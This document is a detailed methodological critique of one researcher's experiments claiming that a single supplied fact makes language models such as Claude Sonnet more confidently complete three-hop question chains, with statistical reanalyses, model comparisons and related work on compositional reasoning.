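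Lathkar explains that rise as anchoring. Sonnet tends to hedge when it has no supplied facts to build on. One confirmed fact makes related facts easier to produce from memory, so Sonnet completes the chain fluently and in specific terms, whether or not the result is true. The passages add to the effect because they often cover the people and places at either end of the chain but not the link between them, so an invented link seems to fit. Sonnet has less to invent when it is given two facts, and nothing to invent when it is given all three.

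This would explain why the rise appears only with passages. It would also matter for iterative retrieval, because a system after its first successful search is in much the same position as Sonnet with one supplied fact.

### The labels stayed the same while the answers changed

Lathkar assigned the labels based on the answers from the run with no supplied facts and kept the same labels for the other runs, so an answer could improve without its label changing.

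Suppose that Sonnet hedges about the currency used where Billy Giles died when given only the passages, but answers "pound sterling" with graph retrieval. The question gets the label 1. When Sonnet is then told that Giles died in Belfast, it answers "pound sterling" without hedging. The answer is correct and the confidence is justified, but because the label is still 1, the answer raises PHC just as a confident error would.

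This may have happened often. By definition, plain retrieval left room for improvement on graph-better questions, so a hint may help more with them than with questions on which even graph retrieval gained nothing. PHC would then rise because the supplied fact was useful.

Accuracy in each run would help settle the matter, but Lathkar's tables for this experiment list only PHC and its significance. Elsewhere, Lathkar defines a measure closer to the claim, the confident hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.6. It was 48.4% for Sonnet on three-hop questions with plain retrieval and no supplied facts, but the tables do not give it for the runs with one, two or three facts.

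Even that rate would need to be reported alongside accuracy, because it can rise while Sonnet makes fewer confident errors. If a supplied fact cut wrong answers from 100 to 60 and confident wrong answers from 48 to 36, for example, the rate would rise from 48% to 60%.

Even in the run with no supplied facts, where the label belongs to the answer that Lathkar scored, it is a poor indicator of whether that answer is wrong. F1 penalises extra words. If plain retrieval leads to "The currency used in Northern Ireland, where Billy Giles died, is the pound sterling", the answer is correct but has an F1 of only 0.29 against the key "pound sterling". If graph retrieval leads to just "pound sterling", it scores 1 and the question counts as graph-better, although both answers are right. If plain retrieval leads to "the euro" and graph retrieval to "the dollar", both score zero and the question gets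 the label 0, although both answers are wrong.

In one table, Lathkar describes the 61 questions with label 0 as ones that plain retrieval answered correctly. But plain retrieval matched the answer key exactly on only six of the 500 MuSiQue questions (1.2%), so at most six of those 61 answers were exact matches. The others may be correct answers in longer sentences, partly correct answers, or errors on which graph retrieval did no better. Graph retrieval was particularly weak here because it followed links for only two steps and often missed the end of a longer chain.

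### The third fact is the answer

In MuSiQue (Trivedi et al.), the answer to the last sub-question is also the answer to the whole question, so Sonnet could copy the answer when the prompt contained all three facts.

Lathkar takes the fall to 0.536 as proof that missing evidence, not poor reasoning, causes the inversion. But a model that reasons badly, misreads passages or relies too much on memory could also copy "pound sterling" from its prompt. If copying makes the answers in both groups similarly short and certain, PHC will approach 0.5 whatever caused the inversion.

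The run with two facts is a better test, because Sonnet still has to supply one hop. PHC was 0.595 in that run, compared with 0.613 with no supplied facts. If missing facts were the only cause, supplying two of the three might have made a larger difference.

The role of the first supplied fact also depends on how the question is structured. The Billy Giles question is a simple chain, in which each answer leads to the next. Trivedi and colleagues also built three-hop questions in which two separate facts are both needed for the third. One of these asks when the first McDonald's opened in England, but identifies McDonald's only as the source of the word "McDonaldization" and England only as the country where Horndean is located. The first supplied fact would be "McDonald's", which Sonnet could probably have worked out unaided and which doesn't help locate Horndean. Anchoring would have to work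 differently here, because the confirmed fact does not lead to the next one. Lathkar's results combine both kinds of question.

### No measurement shows where the missing steps came from

Parametric completion means that the model supplied a fact from memory instead of the retrieved passages, but the experiment measured only wording and word overlap, which don't establish where a fact came from. A right answer could have come from memory or from one of the five passages, as with the Manzanares. Sonnet could have wrongly answered "the euro" because it misremembered a fact or because it misread a passage about the Republic of Ireland.

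Lathkar assumes that the retrieved passages lacked the linking facts. Lathkar could check this by counting how often the search found MuSiQue's supporting paragraph for each hop, and comparing confidence with and without that paragraph. Changing the facts in those paragraphs would then test whether Sonnet used them.

The runs without passages come closest to isolating memory, because any hop that Lathkar did not supply had to come from Sonnet's weights or from a guess. PHC fell from 0.594 to 0.534 in those runs. It should have risen there too if one confirmed fact were enough to trigger confident completion from memory.

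Lathkar concludes that the effect needs both a confirmed fact and passages that seem to support the invented steps. That may be right, but misreading could produce the same pattern. Once Sonnet is given the fact that Giles died in Belfast, it may focus more on a passage that mentions Belfast and take the wrong fact from it. The error would then come from the retrieved text, and a model that extracts facts more accurately could avoid it without relying less on memory.

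The no-passage scores also use labels based on answers that Sonnet gave with passages. They measure how confidence without passages relates to the benefit of graph retrieval over plain retrieval, but they don't measure whether the answers without passages were right.

### Whether chance could explain the rise

The *p*-values in the table come from testing each score against 0.5. Lathkar shuffled the labels 5,000 times to see how often a score that high would occur by chance. The *p*-values of 0.008 and 0.0006 are good evidence that the first two scores with passages are above 0.5. Showing that the second score is higher than the first requires a separate test.

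Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of an AUC, meaning how much it typically varies from one random sample of cases to another:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_1 - 1)(Q_1 - \theta^2) + (n_0 - 1)(Q_2 - \theta^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the AUC, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the two groups, 99 and 61. $Q_1$ is the chance that two random graph-better answers both have higher confidence than one random answer from the other group. $Q_2$ is the chance that one graph-better answer has higher confidence than two random answers from the other group. Without the individual scores, Hanley and McNeil approximate them as

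$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}$$

For a PHC of 0.613, $Q_1$ is 0.442 and $Q_2$ is 0.466, which gives a standard error of 0.045. For 0.656, the standard error is 0.043. The rise of 0.043 is thus about as large as the standard error of either score. (Another of Lathkar's tables puts the graph-better share of these questions at 44% instead of 62%. Using that share would change the standard errors by less than 0.001.)

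If Lathkar had used different questions for the two runs, the standard error of the difference would be 0.062, and the rise would be 0.7 standard errors. A difference normally has to reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant at the 5% level. Under Hanley and McNeil's sample-size formula, two separate groups of questions would need about 1,030 questions each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this size, even in a more lenient one-sided test.

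But both runs used the same questions, and Hanley and McNeil warn that calculations for separate samples do not suit that case. A sample that happens to produce a high PHC in one run may also do so in the other, and this shared variation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The standard error of the difference is then

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_a^2 + SE_b^2 - 2r\,SE_a\,SE_b}$$

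where $r$ is the correlation between the two PHC scores across repeated samples of questions. For the rise from 0.613 to 0.656 to reach the 5% level, $r$ would have to be about 0.88. The same calculation gives the correlation that other comparisons would need:

| Comparison | Change in PHC | Standard errors, if the questions were separate | Correlation needed for the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facts to one fact, with passages | +0.043 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
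| No facts to three facts, with passages | −0.077 | 1.2 | 0.63 |
| One fact to three facts, with passages | −0.120 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| One fact, without passages to with passages | +0.122 | 1.9 | 0.04 |

A correlation of 0.88 is possible if the supplied fact hardly changed which answers sounded confident, but less likely if it changed many answers, as the anchoring account suggests. Lathkar does not report the correlation, but could test the rise directly with a paired bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing random sets of questions, keeping each question's two answers together, and recalculating both scores. Lathkar used this method to compare the F1 scores of different search systems.

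The drop from 0.613 with no facts to 0.536 with three is also uncertain. The score of 0.536 is not significantly above 0.5, but its 95% interval, about 0.44 to 0.63, includes 0.613. Lathkar therefore overstates the result by describing the inversion as eliminated, even apart from the problem that the third fact is the answer.

The two larger differences in the table are more likely to be real. But both involve the highest score in the experiment, and singling it out after seeing the results exaggerates chance differences. One of them also includes the run in which Sonnet had the answer.

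The other suggests that passages affected PHC when Sonnet had one supplied fact. Lathkar also claims that the effect of the fact depends on the passages. Testing this means comparing a rise of 0.043 with a fall of 0.060, a difference of 0.103. If the runs had used separate questions, this difference would be only 1.1 standard errors. The difference would reach the 5% level if the no-fact and one-fact scores had a correlation of about 0.66 both with and without passages, assuming that the correlations between runs with passages and runs without are all alike.

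### A second measure of confidence reverses the result

Lathkar rescored the same saved answers with a fuller measure of confidence, which is the one the search system itself uses. It combines five features of an answer:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Hedging phrases | 0.30 |
| Share of names and numbers | 0.25 |
| Phrases that suggest difficulty, such as "I cannot determine" | 0.20 |
| Share of the names in the question that the answer mentions | 0.15 |
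| Unusual length | 0.10 |

With passages and no supplied facts, PHC on this measure was 0.616, almost the same as before. It fell to 0.589 with one fact and 0.492 with two, and was 0.551 with three. Sonnet's answers had not changed, so whether one confirmed fact strengthens or weakens the inversion depends on how one scores the wording.

The average confidence in each group helps to explain the fall. One supplied fact raised it from 0.803 to 0.825 on the graph-better questions and from 0.773 to 0.798 on the others; Lathkar reports the gains as 0.022 and 0.024. Sonnet sounded slightly more certain in both groups, but the increase was no larger on the questions where anchoring should have produced confident errors. Lathkar suggests that the fact helped Sonnet to reason correctly on some questions and led it to invent steps on others, at nearly equal rates. A general change in wording would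 explain the data equally well. For example, a model that has been told "Belfast" may repeat it in its answer, and both measures give higher scores to answers that contain names.

Lathkar points out that 0.589 is still significantly above 0.5, so the inversion persists with one fact on either measure. But the anchoring claim is that one fact makes the inversion worse, which its persistence alone doesn't show.

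PHC also differed between two runs that supplied no facts. In Lathkar's main study of search systems, Sonnet answered the same 160 questions with plain retrieval, and PHC on the five-feature measure was 0.702. The run without supplied facts in the supplied-fact experiment was meant to reproduce that setting, but PHC on the same measure was 0.616. The average confidence of the graph-better answers was 0.611 in the main study and 0.803 in the experiment. Something other than the questions or the named measure must have changed, perhaps the prompt or the way the program applied the measure. The 0.086 gap in PHC is twice the rise that Lathkar attributes to one confirmed fact.

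The fuller measure can also register careful use of evidence as doubt, because it counts "based on the context" as a sign of difficulty, although a model may write this when a passage states the answer outright. When Lathkar removed the passages in the main study, average confidence rose from 0.611 to 0.882 on the graph-better questions and from 0.522 to 0.866 on the others. Lathkar attributes the lower confidence with passages to Sonnet's use of more citation phrases when the passages answer the question directly. Some of the inversion may therefore reflect how often Sonnet mentions its sources rather than its confidence in its answers.

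### Agreement among repeated answers

Because wording is an indirect sign of confidence, Lathkar also measured how consistent a model's answers were. If one confirmed fact commits a model to a particular completion, the model should give more similar answers when asked the same question several times. Lathkar drew three answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4o, with some randomness in the choice of words, and averaged the F1 between each pair of answers.

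One supplied fact raised agreement by 0.027, to 0.772, on the 99 graph-better questions (*p* = 0.069) and by 0.003, to 0.688, on the other 61 (*p* = 0.88). Lathkar describes this as in the direction anchoring would predict but not significant at the 5% level, and estimates that reaching significance would require five answers per question or at least 220 questions.

The argument depends on the two groups responding differently, but the reported tests examine each group separately. Working back from the *p*-values gives a difference between the two rises of about 0.024, with a standard error of about 0.025. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the supplied fact affected one group more than the other.

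Greater agreement could also mean either that GPT-4o repeated the same invented answer three times or that the supplied fact led it to the right answer three times. Telling these apart requires checking whether the answers are correct, as with PHC. The test also provides little evidence about Sonnet, the model whose rise in PHC it was meant to explain.

### Confident wording before any facts are supplied

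The best-supported result is that, when given passages but no supplied facts, Sonnet tended to sound more certain on these 160 questions when graph retrieval would have earned a higher score. PHC was above 0.5 on both measures in the experiment, at 0.613 and 0.616, and was 0.702 in the main study. Whether Sonnet's confidence came from memory, misread passages or a habit of wording, a system that turned to graph retrieval only when Sonnet hedged would miss many of the questions that would benefit from it.

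The pattern was much weaker on new questions. Lathkar took 200 more three-hop questions from MuSiQue's training set, kept the same model and search index, and calculated new labels. PHC was 0.531, not significantly above 0.5 (*p* = 0.235). Lathkar suggests that the labels were less reliable because the correct answers averaged 1.3 words, compared with 4.2 in the original set, and Sonnet's full sentences earned almost no credit against such short answers. Average F1 was 0.019 with plain retrieval and 0.202 with graph retrieval. If that is the reason, the label depends partly on which system answered more briefly, and the same problem could have affected the original 160 questions.

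## Whether the effect holds at other chain lengths and in other models

If one confirmed fact commits a model to completing a chain from memory, the effect should also appear in models other than Sonnet and on questions with more or fewer than three hops. Lathkar looked for it in shorter and longer chains, in a second dataset, in two more models, and in a system that searches step by step. The effect would appear as a rise in PHC, the AUC of answer confidence for predicting that graph retrieval would do better. Across these checks, PHC rose after the first supplied fact only once, for Anthropic's smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, and only on one of the two measures of confidence.

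### Two, three and four hops

Lathkar repeated the supplied-fact experiment on 264 two-hop and 76 four-hop questions from MuSiQue. The experiment again used Sonnet, the same search index and the same two-feature measure of confidence, which scores hedging phrases and names.

| Correct facts supplied | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.682 | 0.613 | 0.672 |
| One | 0.676 | 0.656 | 0.649 |
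| Two | 0.587 | 0.595 | 0.656 |
| Three | – | 0.536 | 0.486 |
| Four | – | – | 0.533 |

The first fact raised PHC by 0.043 at three hops and lowered it by 0.006 at two and by 0.023 at four. Lathkar concludes that three hops is the "sweet spot" for anchoring. At four hops, confirming one step leaves three, which Lathkar considers too many for Sonnet to invent with confidence.

That conclusion requires the three-hop change to differ from the others, and a different sign is not enough to show that. The three-hop and two-hop changes differ by 0.049. If the no-fact and one-fact scores had a correlation of 0.88, the three-hop rise would just reach significance at the 5% level, but the 0.049 difference would still be only 1.8 standard errors by Hanley and McNeil's formula.

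The bottom of each column is more informative because the third fact in a four-hop question is not yet the answer, so Sonnet could not just copy it. PHC still fell from 0.672 to 0.486, a drop that would be about 2.0 standard errors even if the two runs had used separate questions. This is better evidence than the three-hop run for Lathkar's view that missing facts cause the inversion.

The results in the two-hop column suggest the opposite. Two facts complete the chain there and include the answer, so Sonnet had no gap to fill from memory, yet PHC was 0.587, still significantly above 0.5. The fixed labels offer a simpler explanation. Lathkar assigned them before supplying any facts, so a correct answer copied from the prompt keeps its original label.

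### A peak on one measure and a low point on the other

Lathkar's main study, which supplied no facts, used the five-feature measure. It gives a different picture of how chain length matters.

| Hops | PHC, two features (supplied-fact experiment, no facts) | PHC, five features (main study) | Share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.6 (main study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.682 | 0.528 | 32.8% |
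| Three | 0.613 | 0.702 | 48.4% |
| Four | 0.672 | 0.634 | 30.3% |

PHC is highest at three hops in the main study but lowest at three hops in the supplied-fact experiment. Lathkar's theory is based on the main study. According to this theory, the passages often cover the chain at two hops. At three, Sonnet has memorised enough related facts to invent a plausible link. At four, the chain is too long and Sonnet starts to hedge. Explaining the two-feature scores would require the opposite theory.

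Neither column establishes a peak or a valley. In the main study, the increase from two hops to three is probably real, at 3.2 standard errors, but the fall from three to four is only 0.9 standard errors. In the two-feature column, no two lengths differ by more than 1.3 standard errors.

The choice of measure may not fully explain why the columns disagree, because the two runs have different three-hop scores even when both use all five features.

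Lathkar's two explanations for the two-hop results rely on figures from different columns. One is that PHC did not rise with the first fact because it was already "saturated", which relies on the 0.682. The other is that two-hop questions do not trigger strong inversion in the first place, which relies on the 0.528. The two explanations cannot both be true of the same questions. Also, 0.682 is not a ceiling, since Sonnet reached 0.702 on three-hop questions and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.731.

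The rate of confident wrong answers also peaks at three hops, and by a wider margin. If nearly all the plain-retrieval answers counted as wrong, the rate at three hops would be about three standard errors above the rate at each of the other two lengths. But the rate depends heavily on the confidence cut-off of 0.6. Sonnet's average confidence on three-hop questions was close to that cut-off in the main study and well above it in the supplied-fact experiment.

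Longer chains also leave the model with less evidence. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) examined 2,417 MuSiQue questions and found the needed fact in the retrieved passages for 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops. A difference between two-hop and four-hop questions could therefore come from the length of the chain or from how much of the evidence was retrieved. To separate the two, a study would need to compare questions that have different numbers of hops but the same number of hops missing from the passages.

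### The threshold rule

From these results Lathkar derives an "Anchoring Threshold Law". For a chain of $n$ hops, the smallest number of confirmed facts that can trigger anchoring is

$$k^*(n) = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{3} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Two divided by three rounds down to 0, so a two-hop chain needs no confirmed fact and should show no rise when it gets one. Three-hop and four-hop chains both have a threshold of 1, and a six-hop chain has a threshold of 2.

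| Hops | $k^*$ | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | No rise with one fact | 0.682 to 0.676, no rise |
| Three | 1 | Rise with one fact | 0.613 to 0.656, a rise within the range of chance |
| Four | 1 | Weaker rise with one fact | 0.672 to 0.649, a fall |
| Six | 2 | Rise with two facts, none with one | Not tested |

Lathkar's abstract refers to four confirmed predictions, but the four-hop prediction failed and another is untested. The other two are that PHC rises at three hops and that it does not rise at two. Lathkar proposed the rule to explain those results, so they cannot also serve as tests of it.

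The four-hop result went in the opposite direction from the prediction, although Lathkar calls it "directionally consistent". Lathkar also notes that PHC for four-hop questions was above 0.5 in the main study, but that was measured without supplied facts, so it cannot show what effect a supplied fact has. Lathkar is right that the result is based on too few questions. With 76 questions, each four-hop score has a standard error of about 0.06, so the result does not match the prediction but is too imprecise to refute it.

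A second formula covers the size of the rise, which Lathkar takes to be proportional to

$$f(r) = r^{\alpha}(1-r)^{\beta}, \qquad r = \frac{k^*(n)}{n}$$

Here $r$ is the share of the chain that the supplied facts confirm. The function is largest at $r = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Lathkar treats the three-hop result as the maximum, which puts it at $r = 1/3$, and estimates $\alpha \approx 1$ and $\beta \approx 2$.

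With those values, $f(1/3)$ is 4/27, or 0.148, and $f(1/4)$ is 9/64, or 0.141. The rise at four hops should then be 95% as large as the rise at three, about 0.041. The effect in the table is weaker than that, and PHC fell by 0.023. Other values would fit the data as well, because the position of a single peak determines the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ but not the steepness of the curve. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 20$, for example, the maximum is still at one third, but the predicted four-hop rise shrinks to 59% of the three-hop one.

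Testing the six-hop prediction would require another dataset, because MuSiQue stops at four hops.

### HotpotQA and new MuSiQue questions

Lathkar also ran the experiment on 406 HotpotQA questions that require finding a bridge entity, supplying the dataset's marked supporting sentences instead of intermediate answers. PHC was 0.444 with no supporting sentences, 0.405 with those from the first document, and 0.428 with those from both documents.

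Lathkar reports all three scores as not significant, but the test checks only whether PHC is above 0.5. The *p*-value for the score of 0.405 was 0.9996, which means that almost every random shuffle of the labels gave a higher score. PHC was therefore further below 0.5 than chance would usually produce. On these questions, hedging was a useful sign that an answer needed a better search, and a confirmed fact, if anything, made that sign more useful.

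Lathkar concludes that supplying one fact strengthens inversion only where inversion already exists. MuSiQue's two-hop and four-hop questions contradict this conclusion as stated, because they started with more inversion than the three-hop questions and showed no rise. The conclusion needs chain length as an additional condition, which only the three-hop result supports. The HotpotQA check also changed the dataset, the number of hops, and the form of the supplied fact all at once. The form matters because a whole sentence gives a model more information than a name.

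HotpotQA's 94 comparison questions had a PHC of 0.686 in the main study, although they have only two hops. In the supplied-fact experiment, however, their PHC was 0.42 to 0.43 in all three conditions, so Lathkar had no inversion to manipulate. Lathkar attributes this to the five-feature measure, which gives credit for mentioning the names in the question. That explanation is plausible, and Lathkar accordingly claims only to have observed a pattern in comparison questions, not to have shown its cause. But it also means that the choice of wording features can determine whether a set of questions appears inverted.

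The only new sample of the kind of question that produced the effect is a set of 200 three-hop questions from MuSiQue's training set, which has a PHC of 0.531. Lathkar counts this as a weak positive replication because the score is still above 0.5. The drop from 0.702 is 2.9 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Lathkar blames the short answer keys, but the search index may also have contributed. If Lathkar built it mainly for the original 500 questions, it would have lacked much of the evidence for the 200 new ones. Lathkar did not supply facts for the new questions, so the rise after supplying one fact has not been tested on new three-hop questions.

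### Haiku and Llama with supplied facts

Lathkar gave the original 160 three-hop questions and the same supplied facts to Haiku and to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

| Model and measure | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, two features | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| Haiku, two features | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.626 | 0.533 |
| Llama, two features | 0.616 | 0.591 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
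| Sonnet, five features | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.492 | 0.551 |
| Haiku, five features | 0.614 | 0.662 | 0.565 | 0.461 |

On the two-feature measure, Haiku scored highest with two facts rather than one. Lathkar explains that Haiku has weaker knowledge, so more steps must be confirmed before it invents the rest. This result departs from the threshold rule, which depends only on chain length.

The models' results reverse on the five-feature measure, where PHC rises with one fact for Haiku and falls for Sonnet. Here Lathkar argues that Sonnet uses the fact partly to reason correctly, while Haiku mostly uses it to invent. Haiku therefore resists a single fact on one measure and is especially susceptible to it on the other, and Lathkar attributes both results to Haiku being the less capable model. Because this explanation would fit either outcome, each result gives it little support.

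The average confidence scores show where Haiku's rise came from. One fact raised both models' confidence on the graph-better questions by 0.022. On the other 61 questions, Haiku's confidence fell by 0.006 while Sonnet's rose by 0.024. If anchoring made Haiku more confident in invented answers, the extra confidence should have appeared on the graph-better questions.

Llama's PHC did not rise with one fact. Lathkar suggests that the model isn't capable enough for a single fact to trigger confident invention. Llama's PHC also stayed significantly above 0.5 with all three facts, and Lathkar suggests that a weaker model needs more than three to override what it remembers. But a three-hop question has only three facts, and the last one is the answer, so missing knowledge can't explain a high PHC when Llama has all three in its prompt.

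Lathkar kept Sonnet's labels when testing Haiku and Llama, so PHC measures whether those models' confidence predicts when *Sonnet* would gain from graph retrieval. Using labels from Llama's own answers, Lathkar found a PHC of 0.438 on 32 three-hop questions and described Llama as hedging when it should. With so few questions, the standard error is about 0.1, which is too large to tell whether Llama hedges well, badly or at random.

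### Step-by-step search with GPT-4o

If anchoring also happens in iterative retrieval, a system should make confident errors on three-hop questions more often after its first successful search. Lathkar predicts that these errors would then spoil later searches.

To test this, Lathkar used IRCoT, a method that alternates between writing a reasoning step and searching for more passages. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the smaller GPT-4o mini wrote the reasoning steps. PHC on the 160 questions was 0.575 at the start, 0.557 after the first round, 0.566 after the second and 0.472 after the third. Lathkar acknowledges that the predicted rise did not appear.

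Lathkar argues that GPT-4o shows little inversion to begin with and that Sonnet would show a stronger effect. But Lathkar also cites, as evidence for anchoring, that GPT-4o's answers were slightly more consistent after it was given one fact. If GPT-4o is a poor model for detecting the effect, that evidence is less reliable too.

GPT-4o's inversion is also weak only when a program judges its wording. When Lathkar asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 in another experiment, PHC fell from 0.730 with no supplied facts to 0.684 with one. Even strong inversion therefore did not produce the predicted rise.

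Lathkar treats the average F1 of IRCoT with Sonnet, which was 0.192 and slightly below the 0.195 of plain retrieval, as indirect evidence that Sonnet behaves differently. But a difference of 0.003 in accuracy is not evidence about the model's confidence. Lathkar also gives a more ordinary explanation, that repeated searches of a small index kept returning the same passages.

The test's failure should not count heavily against anchoring, though, because a round of searching does not always confirm exactly one fact. The passages GPT-4o had at the start may have already contained the first hop, and a later search may find nothing new or several facts at once. A better test would sort the answers by how many hops the passages had covered at each stage, regardless of the number of searches.

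### Whether stronger models show more inversion

Lathkar's broadest claim is that inversion increases with a model's ability, so that upgrading a system's model would make its errors harder to detect. Lathkar measured ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare pairs of anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

| Model | Arena rating | Three-hop questions | PHC without supplied facts | Wrong answers with confidence above 0.6 |
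|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1042 | 32 | 0.438 | 27.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1179 | 160 | 0.582 | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o | 1285 | 77 | 0.527 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1294 | 160 | 0.702 | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1350 | 160 | 0.731 | – |

Lathkar reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between ratings and PHC, with *p* = 0.037. The correlation is easy to check. Ranking the models by each column gives the same order except that Haiku and GPT-4o swap places. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, the sum of $d^2$ is 2, and for $m = 5$ models

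$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.90$$

The reported *p*-value of 0.037 is too low. It matches a standard approximation that is unreliable for a sample of only five models. If PHC were unrelated to ability, all $5! = 120$ possible orders of the models would be equally likely. One order matches the ratings perfectly, and four others differ from it only by swapping two adjacent models, which gives a correlation of 0.90. These are the only five orders that reach at least 0.90, and their mirror images are the only five that reach −0.90 or lower. The exact two-sided *p*-value is therefore 10/120, or 0.083, so the trend is not significant at the 5% level.

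The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the ratings. Sonnet's rating is only nine points above GPT-4o's, and swapping the two would lower it to 0.70. Lathkar calls the five-model trend preliminary and suggests that OpenAI's training may have made GPT-4o less prone to confident errors.

The three Claude models make a fairer comparison because they answered the same questions with the same passages and prompt. Their PHC scores rise with model size. The gap of 0.120 between Haiku and Sonnet may well be real, since it is about two standard errors even when the error is calculated as if the models had answered different questions. The gap of 0.029 between Sonnet and Opus is half a standard error. All three scores also use the same labels, whereas Llama's 0.438 uses its own. Haiku's lower score may mean only that different questions are hard for Haiku and Sonnet.

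Lathkar's last column weakens the paper's warning that upgrading within the Claude family makes confident errors harder to catch. When Haiku was wrong, it sounded confident 86.2% of the time, against 48.4% for Sonnet. An operator who replaced Haiku with Sonnet would therefore see a smaller share of confident errors, even though PHC would go up. PHC can be low when a model sounds confident about nearly everything, because its confidence then differs little between the two groups of questions. Lathkar acknowledges this possibility for Haiku but still gives the warning.

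Arena ratings also predicted scores on this task poorly. With plain retrieval, Llama averaged an F1 of 0.292 across the four datasets and Sonnet 0.195, although Llama has by far the lowest rating. Sonnet tends to answer in full sentences, which F1 penalises, and this probably explains much of the gap. Its full-sentence answers would also affect the graph-better labels and the wording-based confidence scores, so part of the trend may reflect writing style.

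### Evidence from other researchers

As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the supplied-fact experiment, and no published test seems to cover the leading models released late in the year. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) cites Lathkar's work as showing that one confirmed fact can raise the rate of confident wrong answers, but Lathkar's tables do not give that rate for the runs with supplied facts.

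Tran's own experiments concern conversations in which a user challenges or corrects an answer, but they show that different kinds of confidence can move in opposite directions. As conversations with Qwen2.5-7B continued, the model's stated confidence fell, while the probability it assigned to the words of its answer often rose. When Tran had the model judge whether its answer was true, the probability of "true" barely changed unless the user had pushed a wrong answer. These findings make a reversal between two wording measures, like the one in Lathkar's results, less surprising.

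The closest independent test is *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026), which gave four models three-hop MuSiQue questions with none, one, two or all three of the supporting paragraphs. The researchers added irrelevant paragraphs so that every prompt with evidence had three paragraphs in total. The models were Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. Before answering, each model had to choose whether to answer or seek more information, and the researchers used the probability of "answer" as its confidence. They measured success by sampling ten answers to each prompt and counting the correct ones.

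Confidence rose with every supporting paragraph, whether or not it made the question answerable. On questions where each hop leads to the next, the first two paragraphs brought confidence to 0.71, but the success rate was only 0.06. The instructions allowed the models to use their own knowledge and to guess, so they could complete the last hop from memory, but they almost never did so correctly.

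A missing earlier hop mattered much less. Success was high when the prompt contained the last paragraph and one of the other two. The models may have remembered the missing fact or found a shortcut to the answer without it. Lathkar always supplied facts in order from the first hop, so never tested this case.

These results support part of the anchoring account, since partial evidence made models more confident without making their answers correct. They do not support a peak at one fact, because the gap between confidence and success was larger with two paragraphs than with one and closed only when models were given the last paragraph. Unlike the experiments behind the anchoring account, these supplied paragraphs instead of answers and measured confidence before the model answered instead of from the answer's wording.

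Li and colleagues did not find inversion either. They grouped prompts by question type and by which paragraphs were present, then correlated confidence with success within each group. The average correlation was weak but positive for all four models, from 0.03 to 0.19, whereas inversion would have made it negative. The trend with model size also differed from Lathkar's. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident, but the larger Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on MuSiQue and on both medical datasets in the study.

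Astaraki and colleagues tested models on chemistry questions and defined overconfidence as stopping a search before having enough evidence. In several models, overconfidence increased with chain length and did not peak at three hops. It was most severe in GPT-5, particularly on three-hop and four-hop questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier version of the model in which Lathkar found the three-hop effect, had the most stable record from one to four hops.

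## How far models can chain facts from memory

To fill in missing hops from memory, a model must recall each fact and use it to find the next. Models often recall the individual facts but fail to connect them, as GPT-J did on the MQuAKE questions. Most models that must answer without writing out their steps fail on chains of four or more hops, even when they know every fact. A model that writes down each intermediate answer can follow a chain about as far as its recall of single facts allows.

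### Knowing both facts and missing the combination

Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. They first found the questions for which a model could answer both hops separately. The gap is the share of those questions that the model still gets wrong when it has to combine the hops. If a model knows both facts for 100 questions but answers only 40 of the combined ones, its gap is 60%. Larger GPT-3 models recalled more single facts, but their gap was no smaller, as Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) note in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*

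The gap persists in newer models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used 18 two-step tasks. Some were factual, such as naming the capital of the country where a landmark is located, and others involved arithmetic or translation. On a mix of four tasks, the gap was 72% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3, with 1 billion weights, and 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. The largest did no better than the version with 70 billion.

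Written reasoning narrowed the gap by varying amounts. The gap was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same generation. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Khandelwal and Pavlick let the reasoning models reason for at most 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They caution that OpenAI's models are proprietary, so o4-mini's improvement may have other causes.

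### Whether the model finds the bridge entity without naming it

A correct answer doesn't show that a model used the bridge entity. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. But the model may have often read "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together, or it may guess the United States because that is a common answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in training text.

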